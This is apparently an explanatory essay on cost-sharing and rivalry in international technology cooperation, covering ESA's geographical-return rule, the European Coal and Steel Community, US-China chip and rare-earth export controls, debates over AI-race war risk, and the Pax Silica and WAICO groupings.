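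Suppose three countries want a satellite with ten equal parts. Firms in countries A and B can make any part for €90 million, while firms in C need €120 million. In an open competition, A's firms win seven parts and B's firms win three. If C's government won't pay for a program that gives its firms no work, A and B must fund the satellite alone. Under geographical return, C's firms make two of the parts that would have gone to A, and C's government pays for them.

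| | Open competition, C stays out | Geographical return |
|---|---|---|
| A pays | €630 million | €450 million |
| B pays | €270 million | €270 million |
| C pays | 0 | €240 million |
| Total cost | €900 million | €960 million |

The satellite costs €60 million more, or about 7%, because less efficient firms make part of it. In return, A's government saves €180 million, although its firms lose work of the same value. The rule is therefore worth its cost if C would otherwise stay out, but the €60 million is wasted if C would have contributed anyway.

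Unlike in the Belgian case, no money moves from one country to another. Geographical return limits each country's industrial gain to what it paid for, so a government worried that its partners will gain more has little to object to. It also requires less trust, because firms earn their share as the agency spends the money.

Nobody seems to have a reliable figure for how much the rule reduces efficiency. In a report for the European Union, Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, criticized it as a major obstacle to competing in the launch market. Critics also link it to delays in Europe's Ariane 6 rocket, though de Selding (2023), in *ESA relaxes prove-it-first requirement for small launchers*, reports that ESA denied in January 2023 that the rule was to blame. According to SpaceNews, defenders reply that governments would contribute less without guaranteed work.

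ESA is loosening its geo-return rule but not abandoning it. In December 2024 a review team recommended simpler accounting and more flexible programs. For the European Launcher Challenge, a competition to develop new rockets, ESA plans to let firms choose their partners freely and then have governments adjust their contributions to match the work their firms have won, which reverses the usual order. Some industry officials were skeptical that governments would accept this (De Selding, *Placing new emphasis on competitiveness, ESA to relax GEO return rules*). Members still committed €22.3 billion at their November 2025 meeting, up 31% from the meeting three years earlier (Aschbacher, 2025, *The European Space Context after ESA's 2025 Ministerial Council Meeting*). Aschbacher, who heads the agency, adds that it will update the rule more widely.

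### How far the Community met its economic aims

Alter and Steinberg call the ECSC "mainly a paper tiger". In 1954 the High Authority admitted that most firms were ignoring its rules on published prices. It tried to allow deviations of up to 2.5%, but the court ruled this illegal. France kept controlling domestic steel prices in violation of the treaty. In 1956 Dutch coal producers challenged a West German bonus for miners that lowered German mines' costs. The court ruled the bonus illegal in 1961, but West Germany didn't repeal it until 1964.

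The shortage that the founders had planned for ended almost at once. American coking coal became cheap and plentiful, and lower transport costs made it easy to ship to Europe, so access to the Ruhr mattered much less to France than it had in 1950. By 1959 there was a glut, with more than 14 million surplus tons of coal in the Ruhr and 7 million in Belgium, and TIME's *Western Europe Old Habits* reported that 20,000 Ruhr miners had lost their jobs.

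The High Authority asked the Council to declare a manifest crisis, which would have let it set quotas. Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands wanted the High Authority's help, but West Germany, France and Italy refused. The six governments agreed to aid for Belgium and otherwise left each country to deal with its own mines. Governments didn't use the crisis powers until 1981, after years of expensive national rescues had failed to save their steelmakers. Quotas then covered about 80% of steel products. Alter and Steinberg suggest that governments were more willing to grant them because the powers would end when the treaty expired in 2002.

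The payments to Belgium kept it in the Community but did not make its mines competitive. The Belgian government kept subsidizing them, partly because closures would have meant strikes and unemployment. Thirty-one Belgian coal firms closed in 1959 and 1960, and by 1967 only 25 of the 62 that existed in 1952 were left. A side payment can persuade a country to join while letting it put off changes it will have to make.

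Poelmans tests whether the Community met another aim, keeping West German heavy industry from dominating again. West Germany's share of the Community's coal output rose from 59% in 1952 to 63% in 1967, while its share of steel output fell from 44% to 41%. German firms merged with one another dozens of times despite the treaty's rules on concentration. Still, the largest German steel group made 11% of the Community's steel in 1969, compared with 23.5% for its largest predecessor before the war. Most of the fall in West Germany's steel share came from the growth of Italy, which had won the right to keep protecting its steelworks for the first five years.

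The historian John Gillingham, whom Alter and Steinberg quote, judged the Community's economic impact "slight". He also credited the Schuman Plan with ending the contest over heavy industry that had wrecked every large attempt to reorganize the Continent since 1918.

### Why the two governments agreed

The British historian Alan Milward gave the best-known account of the Community as a product of national interest. In *The Reconstruction of Western Europe* (1984), he argued that the Schuman Plan rescued Monnet's plan for French industry, which needed German coal and a limit on German competition. Each government then bargained for what its own industry wanted. In *The European Rescue of the Nation-State* (1992), he argued more generally that governments gave up some powers to strengthen their states. In one of his examples, the Belgian government could neither save its coal mines nor close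 them quickly without help, and the Community gave it money and time.

*The United States and the Schuman Plan* (2009) takes a similar view, treating the Community as the result of ordinary political bargains in which France set out to limit the advantages of German heavy industry. The record supports this view well. Belgium and Italy won exemptions, France won access to coal, and governments ignored the High Authority whenever it stopped being useful to them. European idealism does not easily explain the 1959 vote.

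French and German governments had pursued their national interests for decades without finding a bargain, so those interests alone don't explain why one was possible in 1950. Historians who stress outside conditions point to American pressure. The threat to lift the steel limit pushed France to make an offer, and American officials pushed the Germans to accept terms they disliked. In early 1951 John McCloy, the American high commissioner in Germany, pressed the Ruhr industrialists to break up their coal-selling cartel, which had become the main obstacle to a treaty. The Soviet threat gave both countries a reason to want a strong Western Europe. American troops were stationed in West Germany, which had no army until 1955.

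These conditions shaped each side's interests. France would have had good reason to fear a German recovery if German steel could quickly have been turned into tanks. The gap in gains was no smaller than earlier ones. The Community made about 42 million tonnes of steel in 1952 and 90 million in 1967, so Poelmans's shares imply that West German output grew by about 18 million tonnes and French output by about 9 million. By Grieco's formula, France would have preferred this to no growth at all as long as its sensitivity to gaps was below 0.95. Britain had the same threshold toward Germany before 1914, when German industrial growth helped pay for a battle fleet.

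Two armed rivals would lack most of what made the coal and steel bargain possible. They would probably have no protector strong enough to press them both, and no common enemy that each feared more than it feared the other. Neither would be recovering from defeat and occupation, which may be the most important difference. West Germany's heavy industry was already under foreign control, so sharing control with France was an improvement. A state that controls its own industry would lose some of that control by sharing it.

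Even with all these advantages, the six governments failed to pool their armies. They signed a treaty for a European Defense Community in 1952, but the French parliament rejected it two years later. West Germany then rearmed within NATO, the American-led alliance. This settled the question of its military strength, which pooling coal and steel had not done.

The ECSC could also enforce its rules loosely because its members relied on the American alliance, not those rules, for their safety. They broke the price and subsidy rules for years without frightening one another. For rivals without a protector, a hidden subsidy or an unreported furnace might be a sign of rearmament. They would need much stricter inspection than the High Authority ever carried out, and would have to agree on it while each still feared what the other's inspectors might learn.

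## The United States and China: chips, minerals and the AI race

The United States and China are armed rivals without a common protector, but they need each other's products. Since 2022 each government has tried to use that dependence to pressure the other.

### What each side needs from the other

No country makes advanced AI chips by itself. American firms, above all Nvidia, design most of them, using largely American software. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes nearly all of the most advanced ones with lithography machines that only ASML sells. Chinese firms depend on foreign companies at almost every step. American technology is so common in this supply chain that the US government claims the right to stop even a Taiwanese factory from selling to Chinese buyers.

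China's position is strongest in rare earths, a group of 17 metals that are fairly common in the ground but hard to separate from one another. The International Energy Agency estimated that in 2024 China mined about 60% of the world's rare earths used in magnets, refined 91% of them and made 94% of the magnets. These magnets are used in chipmaking machines and in the motors that drive electric cars, drones and missile fins.

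A car factory without magnets stops within weeks, while an AI developer without the best chips keeps working with what it has and falls behind over years. Rare earth refining would also be quicker to replace than advanced chipmaking equipment. It is an old, dirty process that other countries gave up because Chinese firms did it more cheaply, so a government willing to pay could rebuild the industry. Copying ASML's best machine is much harder. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese laboratory had built a prototype that produced the right kind of light but had not yet made a working chip.

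### How a trading network becomes a weapon

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman (2019) described this kind of pressure in *Weaponized Interdependence*. They pointed out that in many networks most of the traffic passes through a few hubs, because each newcomer gains most by joining the hub that others already use. Such networks can concentrate power, whereas liberals had expected trade and communication networks to spread it, since everyone in a network depends on others. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and cut an opponent off (the "chokepoint effect").

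One of their examples is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative whose messages banks use to arrange payments abroad. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorist money. In 2012 American and European pressure led SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks, and Iran then struggled to collect payment for its oil.

A government that hosts a hub can use it as leverage only if it has laws and agencies that let it give orders to the firms involved. The United States had an export-control system left over from the Cold War, and China passed a comparable law in 2020. Using a chokepoint tends to weaken it, since a country that has lost access once has good reason to look for another supplier or build its own supply.

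### Controls and counter-controls

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead of rivals in key technologies was no longer enough. The United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible", which was a goal about relative gains. Within three weeks, on October 7, the Commerce Department barred the sale to China of chips above certain speeds and of machines for making advanced chips. It also barred Americans from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips.

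Nvidia responded by designing slightly weaker chips for China, and the department lowered the limits a year later. The Netherlands and Japan, the other main producers of chipmaking machines, added their own restrictions in 2023. In December 2024 Washington restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to China, and the next day China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony, three minor metals with military uses, to the United States.

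In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Framework, which extended the controls to the whole world. It let 18 allies and partners buy AI chips almost freely and kept the ban on sales to China, Russia and about twenty other countries. Most other countries, including India, Poland and Switzerland, could import only about 50,000 advanced chips each over the next few years unless they met special conditions. The aim was to keep chips from reaching China through third countries and to keep most of the world's AI computing in friendly countries. On May 13, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration withdrew the framework, arguing that it burdened American firms and insulted dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. The administration has since preferred agreements with selected partners, such as Pax Silica,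 a supply-chain group covered in the next section.

In April 2025, as American tariffs on Chinese goods climbed to 145%, China found a stronger response by requiring export licenses for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Applicants had to describe how they would use the magnets, so the licenses gave Beijing information about foreign factories as well as the power to halt their production.

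After a pause over the summer, both sides went further. In late September the Commerce Department extended its blacklist to any company at least half owned by a firm already on it. On October 9 China added five more rare earths to its export controls and required licenses even for goods that foreign factories made with Chinese rare earths, if these made up as little as 0.1% of the goods' value. This requirement nearly copied the American rule that covers foreign factories using American technology. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff.

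Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed on a truce in South Korea on October 30, 2025. China suspended the October controls, promised general licenses for rare earths, gallium and germanium, and ended its investigations of American chip firms, according to Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China*. The United States cut one of its tariffs by ten percentage points and delayed the new blacklist rule until November 10, 2026.

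The two governments described the truce differently. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) says China promised to "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls on critical minerals. Hindustan Times' *China to suspend some rare earth curbs, US chip firm probes* (2025) describes a narrower commitment that both sides had announced earlier, a one-year suspension of the October controls. Later events fit the narrower version better. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese government still maintained that its controls were lawful and that it reviewed applications for civilian use, according to Texas Public Radio's *The aftermath of Trump-Xi summit* (2026).

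### Why both sides stopped

Grieco's formula helps explain why the truce came only after China had shown that it could retaliate. In an invented example, chip controls reduce the US payoff by 1 and China's by 3. The American government's utility then changes by −1 + 2k, where k is its sensitivity to gaps in payoffs, so it gains from the controls if k is above 0.5. China can then withhold minerals, which reduces the US payoff by another 2 and its own by another 0.5.

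| | American loss | Chinese loss | American utility | Chinese utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls alone | 1 | 3 | −1 + 2k | −3 − 2k |
| Chip controls and mineral controls | 3 | 3.5 | −3 + 0.5k | −3.5 − 0.5k |

Withholding minerals makes China poorer, but it is still China's better choice if its k is above a third. For the United States, the whole exchange is now worth it only if k is above 6, far higher than any value the earlier cases suggest. Both governments would do better with no controls.

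The actual truce stopped short of that. Each side shelved its newest and broadest measure but kept most of the older ones. The example also leaves out time. If China expects to make its own advanced chips eventually, and the United States expects to refine its own rare earths, both have reason to keep a truce only as long as they need it.

That may be why the truce is so short. In September 2026 the two governments extended it by two months, and China kept its rare-earth restrictions suspended until January 10, according to Outlook India's *US-China Trade Truce Extended* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the White House was still trying to get rare-earth shipments back to what it called appropriate levels.

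Washington has both loosened and tightened its chip rules. In December 2025 Trump decided to allow sales to China of the H200, one of Nvidia's best previous-generation chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy and that Chinese firms were ordering few of them, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. On November 16 the Commerce Department restricted Chinese firms' use of advanced chips in overseas data centers, where they can rent computing power without importing chips.

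### What the controls have done

The rare-earth controls worked almost at once. In May 2025 China's magnet exports were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford closed a Chicago car factory for a week because it was short of magnets. In July the US Defense Department invested $400 million in MP Materials, which owns the only large American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed the company a minimum price for ten years.

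The chip controls also cost American firms money. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in one quarter of 2025, after Washington stopped sales of a chip the company had designed for China. That October Jensen Huang, its chief executive, said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero.

Much of the business that Nvidia lost has gone to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms firm that Washington has blacklisted since 2019. In 2023 Huawei surprised American officials by selling a phone with an advanced chip from SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. SMIC made it without ASML's best machines by running older ones over the same chip several times, which is slower and ruins more chips. The Chinese AI developer DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial live traffic for one of its models, according to TechNode. Serving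 a finished model to users is usually less demanding than training a new one, so this does not show that Huawei can replace Nvidia for everything.

Huawei's main difficulty is making enough chips. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

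Epoch AI had found earlier that the capacity of the leading AI supercomputers doubled about every nine months. At that pace, the 14-fold gap equals a little under three years of growth. Comparing two sites gives only a rough idea of the gap between the two countries, since it misses the many smaller Chinese data centers and the capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad.

The controls probably explain part of this gap, since Chinese firms bought Nvidia chips in large numbers whenever Washington allowed it. The controls also strengthened Huawei by removing its main competitor. Trump has acknowledged that China will develop its own chips if the United States refuses to sell them, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). But China was spending heavily on its own chip industry years before 2022, so it is hard to say how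 much later Huawei's chips would have arrived without the controls.

### Who is ahead

The 2026 AI Index from Stanford University covers models, money, research and use, and which country leads depends on the measure. In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% on a ranking based on people's blind comparisons of chatbot answers. The leading models score about 1,500, so the gap is about 40 points, which means people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. Developers in both countries have released much stronger models since.

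| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Best model, March 2026 (AI Index) | Ahead by 2.7% | |
| Private investment in AI, 2025 (AI Index) | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion |
| Capacity of a leading data center, 2026 (Epoch AI) | 100 | about 7 |
| Research papers, citations and patents (AI Index) | | Ahead in number |
| Industrial robots installed, 2024 (International Federation of Robotics) | 34,200 | 295,000 |

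Chinese state spending offsets part of the investment gap, but American private investment grew from about 12 times China's in 2024 to 23 times in 2025. The small gap in model quality is therefore more surprising than the gaps in investment and computing, and it fits Furman's expectation that knowledge about AI will keep spreading.

AI use is harder to compare. The AI Index ranks the United States 24th worldwide, with 28.3% of its people using generative AI, against 61% in Singapore. A Chinese official survey counted 515 million users in mid-2025, or 36.5% of the population. The two counts use different methods, so they can't show which country uses AI more. China clearly leads in factories, at least by the number of robots, and by Ding's argument about diffusion, this lead could matter more in the long run than having the best model.

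The two governments also have different goals. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, aims for global technological dominance. China's "AI Plus" program, from the following month, aims to put AI into most of the economy and sets a target of 90% use for AI devices and agents by 2030. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) observes that Chinese leaders do not seem intent on being the first to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

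Because their goals differ so much, each government can believe it is winning. Trump said in September 2026 that the United States led by at least a year. Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand (Asia Times, 2026). Some of this is for show, but it could calm both sides if each believes its own claims. American and Chinese delegates to a 2025 dialogue agreed that a full break between the two economies would be "unbearable" (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, 2025).

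A Chinese government that cared mainly about factories would be less reassuring if AI soon began to improve itself quickly, because it might then decide that it had been measuring the wrong thing. In Washington, Trump has repeated that whoever wins in AI wins altogether. A government that believes this has reason to fear second place, however large its absolute gains.

### Could falling behind lead to an attack?

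This fear raises the question of whether the losing side might use force. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree about how dangerous the race is. RAND and Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned their papers. One is by James Fearon, whose model of the commitment problem explained why a declining state might attack.

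Fearon thinks advanced AI will not undo the effects of nuclear weapons. Before 1945, a country's safety depended on the size of its army and its economy. North Korea has less than half South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but no great power can safely invade it, because North Korea could destroy cities in return. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction rather than a wrestling match. The side that cares more can bid higher by taking a greater risk of nuclear war, even if it is losing on the battlefield. An AI boom that made the United States many times richer than China would therefore not let it conquer China.

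AI could change this only if it let one side destroy all of the other's nuclear weapons at once, or stop every weapon that survived. A first strike would have to find every submarine, mobile launcher and hidden warhead at the same moment. That would take thousands of steps that nobody can rehearse, and the target could use decoys to make the search harder. A perfect missile shield would not stop a warhead that arrived by sea or in smuggled cargo. A state can also choose between plans by flipping a coin in private, and no computer can predict the result.

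Under the commitment model from the British case, nuclear retaliation makes war so costly that a declining state would do better to concede everything than to attack, however fast it is falling behind. Powell's argument also suggests that a declining state has less reason to attack, since its rival's gains from AI matter less if it cannot be conquered.

Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, describe a case that could weaken this reassurance. If AI made progress in detecting submarines ten times faster by 2030, navies would see a century's worth of advances by 2040, and submarines that rely on staying hidden might no longer be safe. Fearon's paper includes one possible answer, stationing missile submarines in inland waters such as Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. But moving them would take years, and a breakthrough might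 come sooner. The tenfold figure is an assumption, not a forecast.

Fearon also makes an exception for territory that a nuclear power could lose without risking its survival. For example, better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Taiwan, where a limited war is easiest to imagine, is also the world's most important chokepoint because its factories make the most advanced chips.

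Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, starts from what leaders believe about AI rather than what it can do. A government that expected its rival's AI to make it helpless might attack to prevent that, even if the expectation was wrong. Besides war, Mueller lists cyberattacks, sabotage of data centers or power supplies, and the assassination of researchers as options. Nuclear weapons are a poor deterrent against such attacks, because nobody would expect a nuclear response to a fire in a data center. Threats of retaliation work even less well if the attacker thinks nobody could prove its guilt. A government losing the race might even accept damage to its own AI industry to damage a better one.

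Mueller thinks such an attack is unlikely because leaders usually avoid large risks and deterrence has often worked. China might also prefer to let American firms pay for the breakthroughs and then copy them, in which case espionage would be more useful to it than sabotage. Mueller advises the leader in the race not to exaggerate what AI will do for its armed forces. That advice is hard to reconcile with publicly claiming that the winner takes everything. Rendall and colleagues add that countries can't count AI systems as they count missiles, so two governments could each expect to win the same war.

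Fearon's account of what well-informed leaders ought to conclude is mostly compatible with Mueller's account of how frightened leaders might conclude something else. If both are right, the greatest danger would come from small, deniable attacks, which might lead to a larger war that neither side wanted.

### Whether a faster race is safer

If beliefs matter so much, a faster race could make conflict more or less likely. The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the period before artificial general intelligence, or AGI, when governments can't tell what their rivals have. The longer this period lasts, the more chances they have to misjudge each other, so Kreps would prefer to get through it quickly, provided that governments can observe one another's progress from published tests, the size of computing sites and similar signs. AGI itself might then help by showing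 leaders how the other side would probably interpret a blockade or a troop movement.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks the speed of the AI race makes it dangerous. Companies in a close race cut corners on safety, and the leading ones have written into their policies that they may relax their safeguards if competitors do. When Brundage wrote, outside testers often had only days or weeks with a new model, though companies had sometimes held earlier models back for months. In a military race, automated systems on both sides could react to each other faster than people could stop them. The balance in AI could also change within weeks, while the Cold War rivals had years to work out how to live with nuclear weapons.

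Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expected AI to do nearly all valuable computer work better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Progress since then has been much closer to Brundage's forecast. That does not refute Kreps, who wanted a fast race as long as it was visible, but the race has sped up without becoming much more open. Trump said after the September 2026 summit that the United States was too far ahead to share its work with China, adding, "I'm not looking to open it up."

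The chip controls may make this worse. Brundage wants common safety standards that countries can check. The location of advanced chips is easiest to check, because only a few firms make them. If China builds a separate supply chain, outsiders will know less about it, and the two countries will have less reason to negotiate. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the collection, propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and firms instead of a treaty. A later section describes their proposal.

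### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

The two governments first held official talks on AI in May 2024 but did not continue them. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue, which Beijing soon confirmed, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, called it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without such a dialogue.

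Xi visited Washington in late September. The main American record of the visit is the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes at length. The two countries set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Trump's preferred name for AI is "super intelligence"), with the next exchange due by November, and agreed on a channel for reporting incidents. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's one-page statement also mentions the channel and the November dialogue.

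Trump and Xi met again on November 19 in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asian and Pacific economies, and the records of this meeting differ more. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. The Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), relies on the state news agency Xinhua. It reports Xi as saying that both countries should guard against the risks of AI and keep it always under human control. This is a broader statement, and it is Xi's own proposal rather than a joint commitment.

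| Point | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Channel for AI incidents, September | White House fact sheet | Foreign Ministry statement |
| AI dialogue, with a session by November | White House fact sheet | Foreign Ministry statement |
| Use of the term "super intelligence" | White House fact sheet | Chinese reports still use "artificial intelligence" |
| Humans in all major military decisions that use AI, November | Bessent's television interview | Xi's general remark about human control |

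Voice of America reports that no written statement released after the Shenzhen talks includes the agreement Bessent described. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would check it. The two governments would have to decide which operations count as major and how much a person must do before a decision counts as human. Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that people, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons, so Bessent's version would extend that promise to conventional forces.

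Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, did issue a joint written declaration on nuclear weapons in Shenzhen. They repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised to discuss how to reduce nuclear risks. Fearon's argument depends on this kind of shared understanding, though Chinese commentators doubt that China should join negotiations while its arsenal is so much smaller than those of the other two countries.

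None of this has slowed the economic contest. The new American limits on rented computing power came three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) saw the chip curbs and unfinished tariff deal as tests of the improved relationship. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Florida, a few weeks before China's pause on rare-earth restrictions ends on January 10.

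## The US-led and China-led AI groupings, and the countries between them

While bargaining with each other, the United States and China also recruited other countries. In December 2025 Washington launched Pax Silica, a coalition to secure the AI supply chain, from mines to finished models. In July 2026 Beijing founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which promises to spread AI to developing countries. Pax Silica usually admits countries because of something they produce, while most WAICO members join as users of AI.

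### Who supplies what in Pax Silica

Seven governments signed the founding declaration of Pax Silica: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the American technology think tank ITIF. India joined in February, on the last day of an AI summit it was hosting, sooner than Bhandari had expected (*India Signs the Pax Silica*, 2026). The EU joined as a bloc in June, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

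In April, analysts at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, wrote that the State Department seemed to choose members for their capabilities. The table combines their account with *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (Jerusalem Strategic Tribune), *Dissecting the "Pax" in Pax Silica and Manila's Opportunity* (Australian Institute of International Affairs) and *باكس سيليكا.. التحالف الذي يعيد رسم خريطة القوة*, an opinion article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan.

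| Country | What it brings |
|---|---|
| United States | Chip design and frontier models |
| Netherlands | Lithography machines |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory |
| Japan | Specialty chemicals, and about half of the world's silicon wafers |
| Australia | Critical minerals |
| India | Engineers and some mineral processing |
| Israel, United Kingdom | Chip design |
| UAE, Qatar | Energy and capital; in the UAE also computing sites and ports |
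| Singapore | Transport and data links in the Indo-Pacific |
| Taiwan (a partner, not a signatory) | Chip manufacturing |

Of the four biggest net exporters of AI hardware, only South Korea is among the 21 coalition participants that The National listed in June. Thailand and Malaysia are missing, and Taiwan takes part without signing. The Atlantic Council says that Australia and India can't supply enough minerals on their own, so members still depend on mining countries outside the coalition.

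The *Pax Silica Declaration* commits its signatories to little. They "encourage" partnerships and "intend" to strengthen cooperation. On access to the whole range of AI technology, which poorer members probably care about most, they say they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners". The declaration sets no deadlines, budgets or penalties.

The money comes through separate deals. At least three members have made commitments through their sovereign wealth funds. Some of these deals predate Pax Silica. In October 2025, the Emirati state holding company ADQ put $600 million into a $1.8 billion minerals consortium that also includes the US government's development finance agency. The UAE and the United States are also developing an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. In June 2026, Jacob Helberg, the US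 under secretary of state who runs Pax Silica, announced Pax Pass, a scheme that uses advance approval to speed members' AI cargo through Panama.

ORF America's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* describes this as a hub-and-spoke model, in which Washington makes a separate agreement with each partner to use that partner's comparative advantage. The model is flexible, but each partner bargains alone with the strongest member. Signatories get "concierge" help buying American AI products, for example, but their own companies appear ineligible for the export packages the US Commerce Department is putting together.

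On November 15, 2026, the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom signed the San Francisco Declaration, whose text appears in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). They agreed that they want to protect technology that would give hostile actors a military advantage or undue economic leverage, as well as infrastructure such as ports, power supplies and data networks. They also resolved to set up working groups, with five proposed, on subjects including supply chains and security.

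This declaration also provides no money and creates no enforceable duties. The Netherlands and the EU did not sign it, so the country that controls the tightest chokepoint is missing from the coalition's main statement on protecting such technology. The Dutch government does restrict exports of lithography machines under its own rules.

### The organization in Shanghai

WAICO has a firmer legal form. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on July 16, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). Eight more countries, Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam, signed two weeks later, according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (Fudan University, 2026). The number has since reached 38, and the agreement took effect on November 26, according to the Russian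 article *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (Клерк.ру).

Waico's members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa, Ethiopia, Malaysia and Serbia. No EU member or country from the G7 group of rich democracies joined, as The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* points out.

SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, summarizes WAICO's founding agreement. A Council of members makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. WAICO is supposed to train people, widen access to AI, match countries that need AI with suppliers, and support the United Nations' work on AI. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) also lists harmonizing technical standards among WAICO's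 functions. The standards work could matter more than the training, because a country that adopts one supplier's standards finds it harder to buy from another.

The concrete offers so far come from the Chinese government. At a conference the day after the signing, Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programs and seminars over five years. He also promised cooperation centers with six regional groups, including the African Union, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries (*Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, 2026). The training places come to 1,000 a year. Even if WAICO's other members received all of them, each would get fewer than 30 a year, enough to help a ministry but too few to change a country's transition capacity.

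In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert comments, Veronika Blablová writes that little is known about WAICO's funding or projects. Blablová thinks WAICO mostly brings together work China was already doing with individual countries.

WAICO held its first summit in Beijing in November. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that an Iranian official at the summit called for fair and affordable access to AI models and computing power for all countries. China has not promised computing power on that scale, and its own developers are short of chips.

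### Kazakhstan joins both

Kazakhstan is the only country on both The National's June list of Pax Silica participants and SESEC's list of 37 WAICO members. Its AI minister went to Shanghai for the signing, and its president said there that he appreciated China's leadership in founding the organization, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*.

A country can belong to both Pax Silica and WAICO because neither requires much of its members. Pax Silica's members say they will cooperate to protect sensitive technology from undue access, while WAICO's members want to make AI technology more accessible. Kazakhstan can for now accept what each side offers, but if either commitment were strict, it might have to refuse a Chinese request to satisfy Washington, or the reverse.

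Members of both groupings feel more pressure from their need to buy AI technology than from the agreements they have signed. Pax Silica members need American chips and models, and the US government claims the legal power to stop their sale. WAICO members may come to depend similarly on Chinese models, equipment and standards. The European Coal and Steel Community, by contrast, had a levy, a court and the power to fine firms, and its payments to Belgium followed rules that no member could change alone.

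### When Washington cut off foreign users

In 2026 the United States showed how quickly access to the best AI models could end. When Anthropic wanted to extend access to its strongest model beyond the American organizations on the April list, the US government objected, citing security and a shortage of computing power, according to Leicht. By late May a few American firms had been using the best available model for two months while everyone else waited. An executive order then gave the US government exclusive access to new frontier models for up to 30 days before their release.

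In June the Commerce Department went further and forced Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from its latest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, The National reports. The order therefore covered foreigners working at American firms.

Reports differ on the reason for the order. Anthropic says the department cited a risk that hostile actors could compromise and obtain the models. Leicht describes the order as the administration's way of settling a cybersecurity dispute with the company. Anthropic had already refused to remove protections from its technology, and President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using it. Foreign customers may therefore have lost access because of a dispute that had little to do with them.

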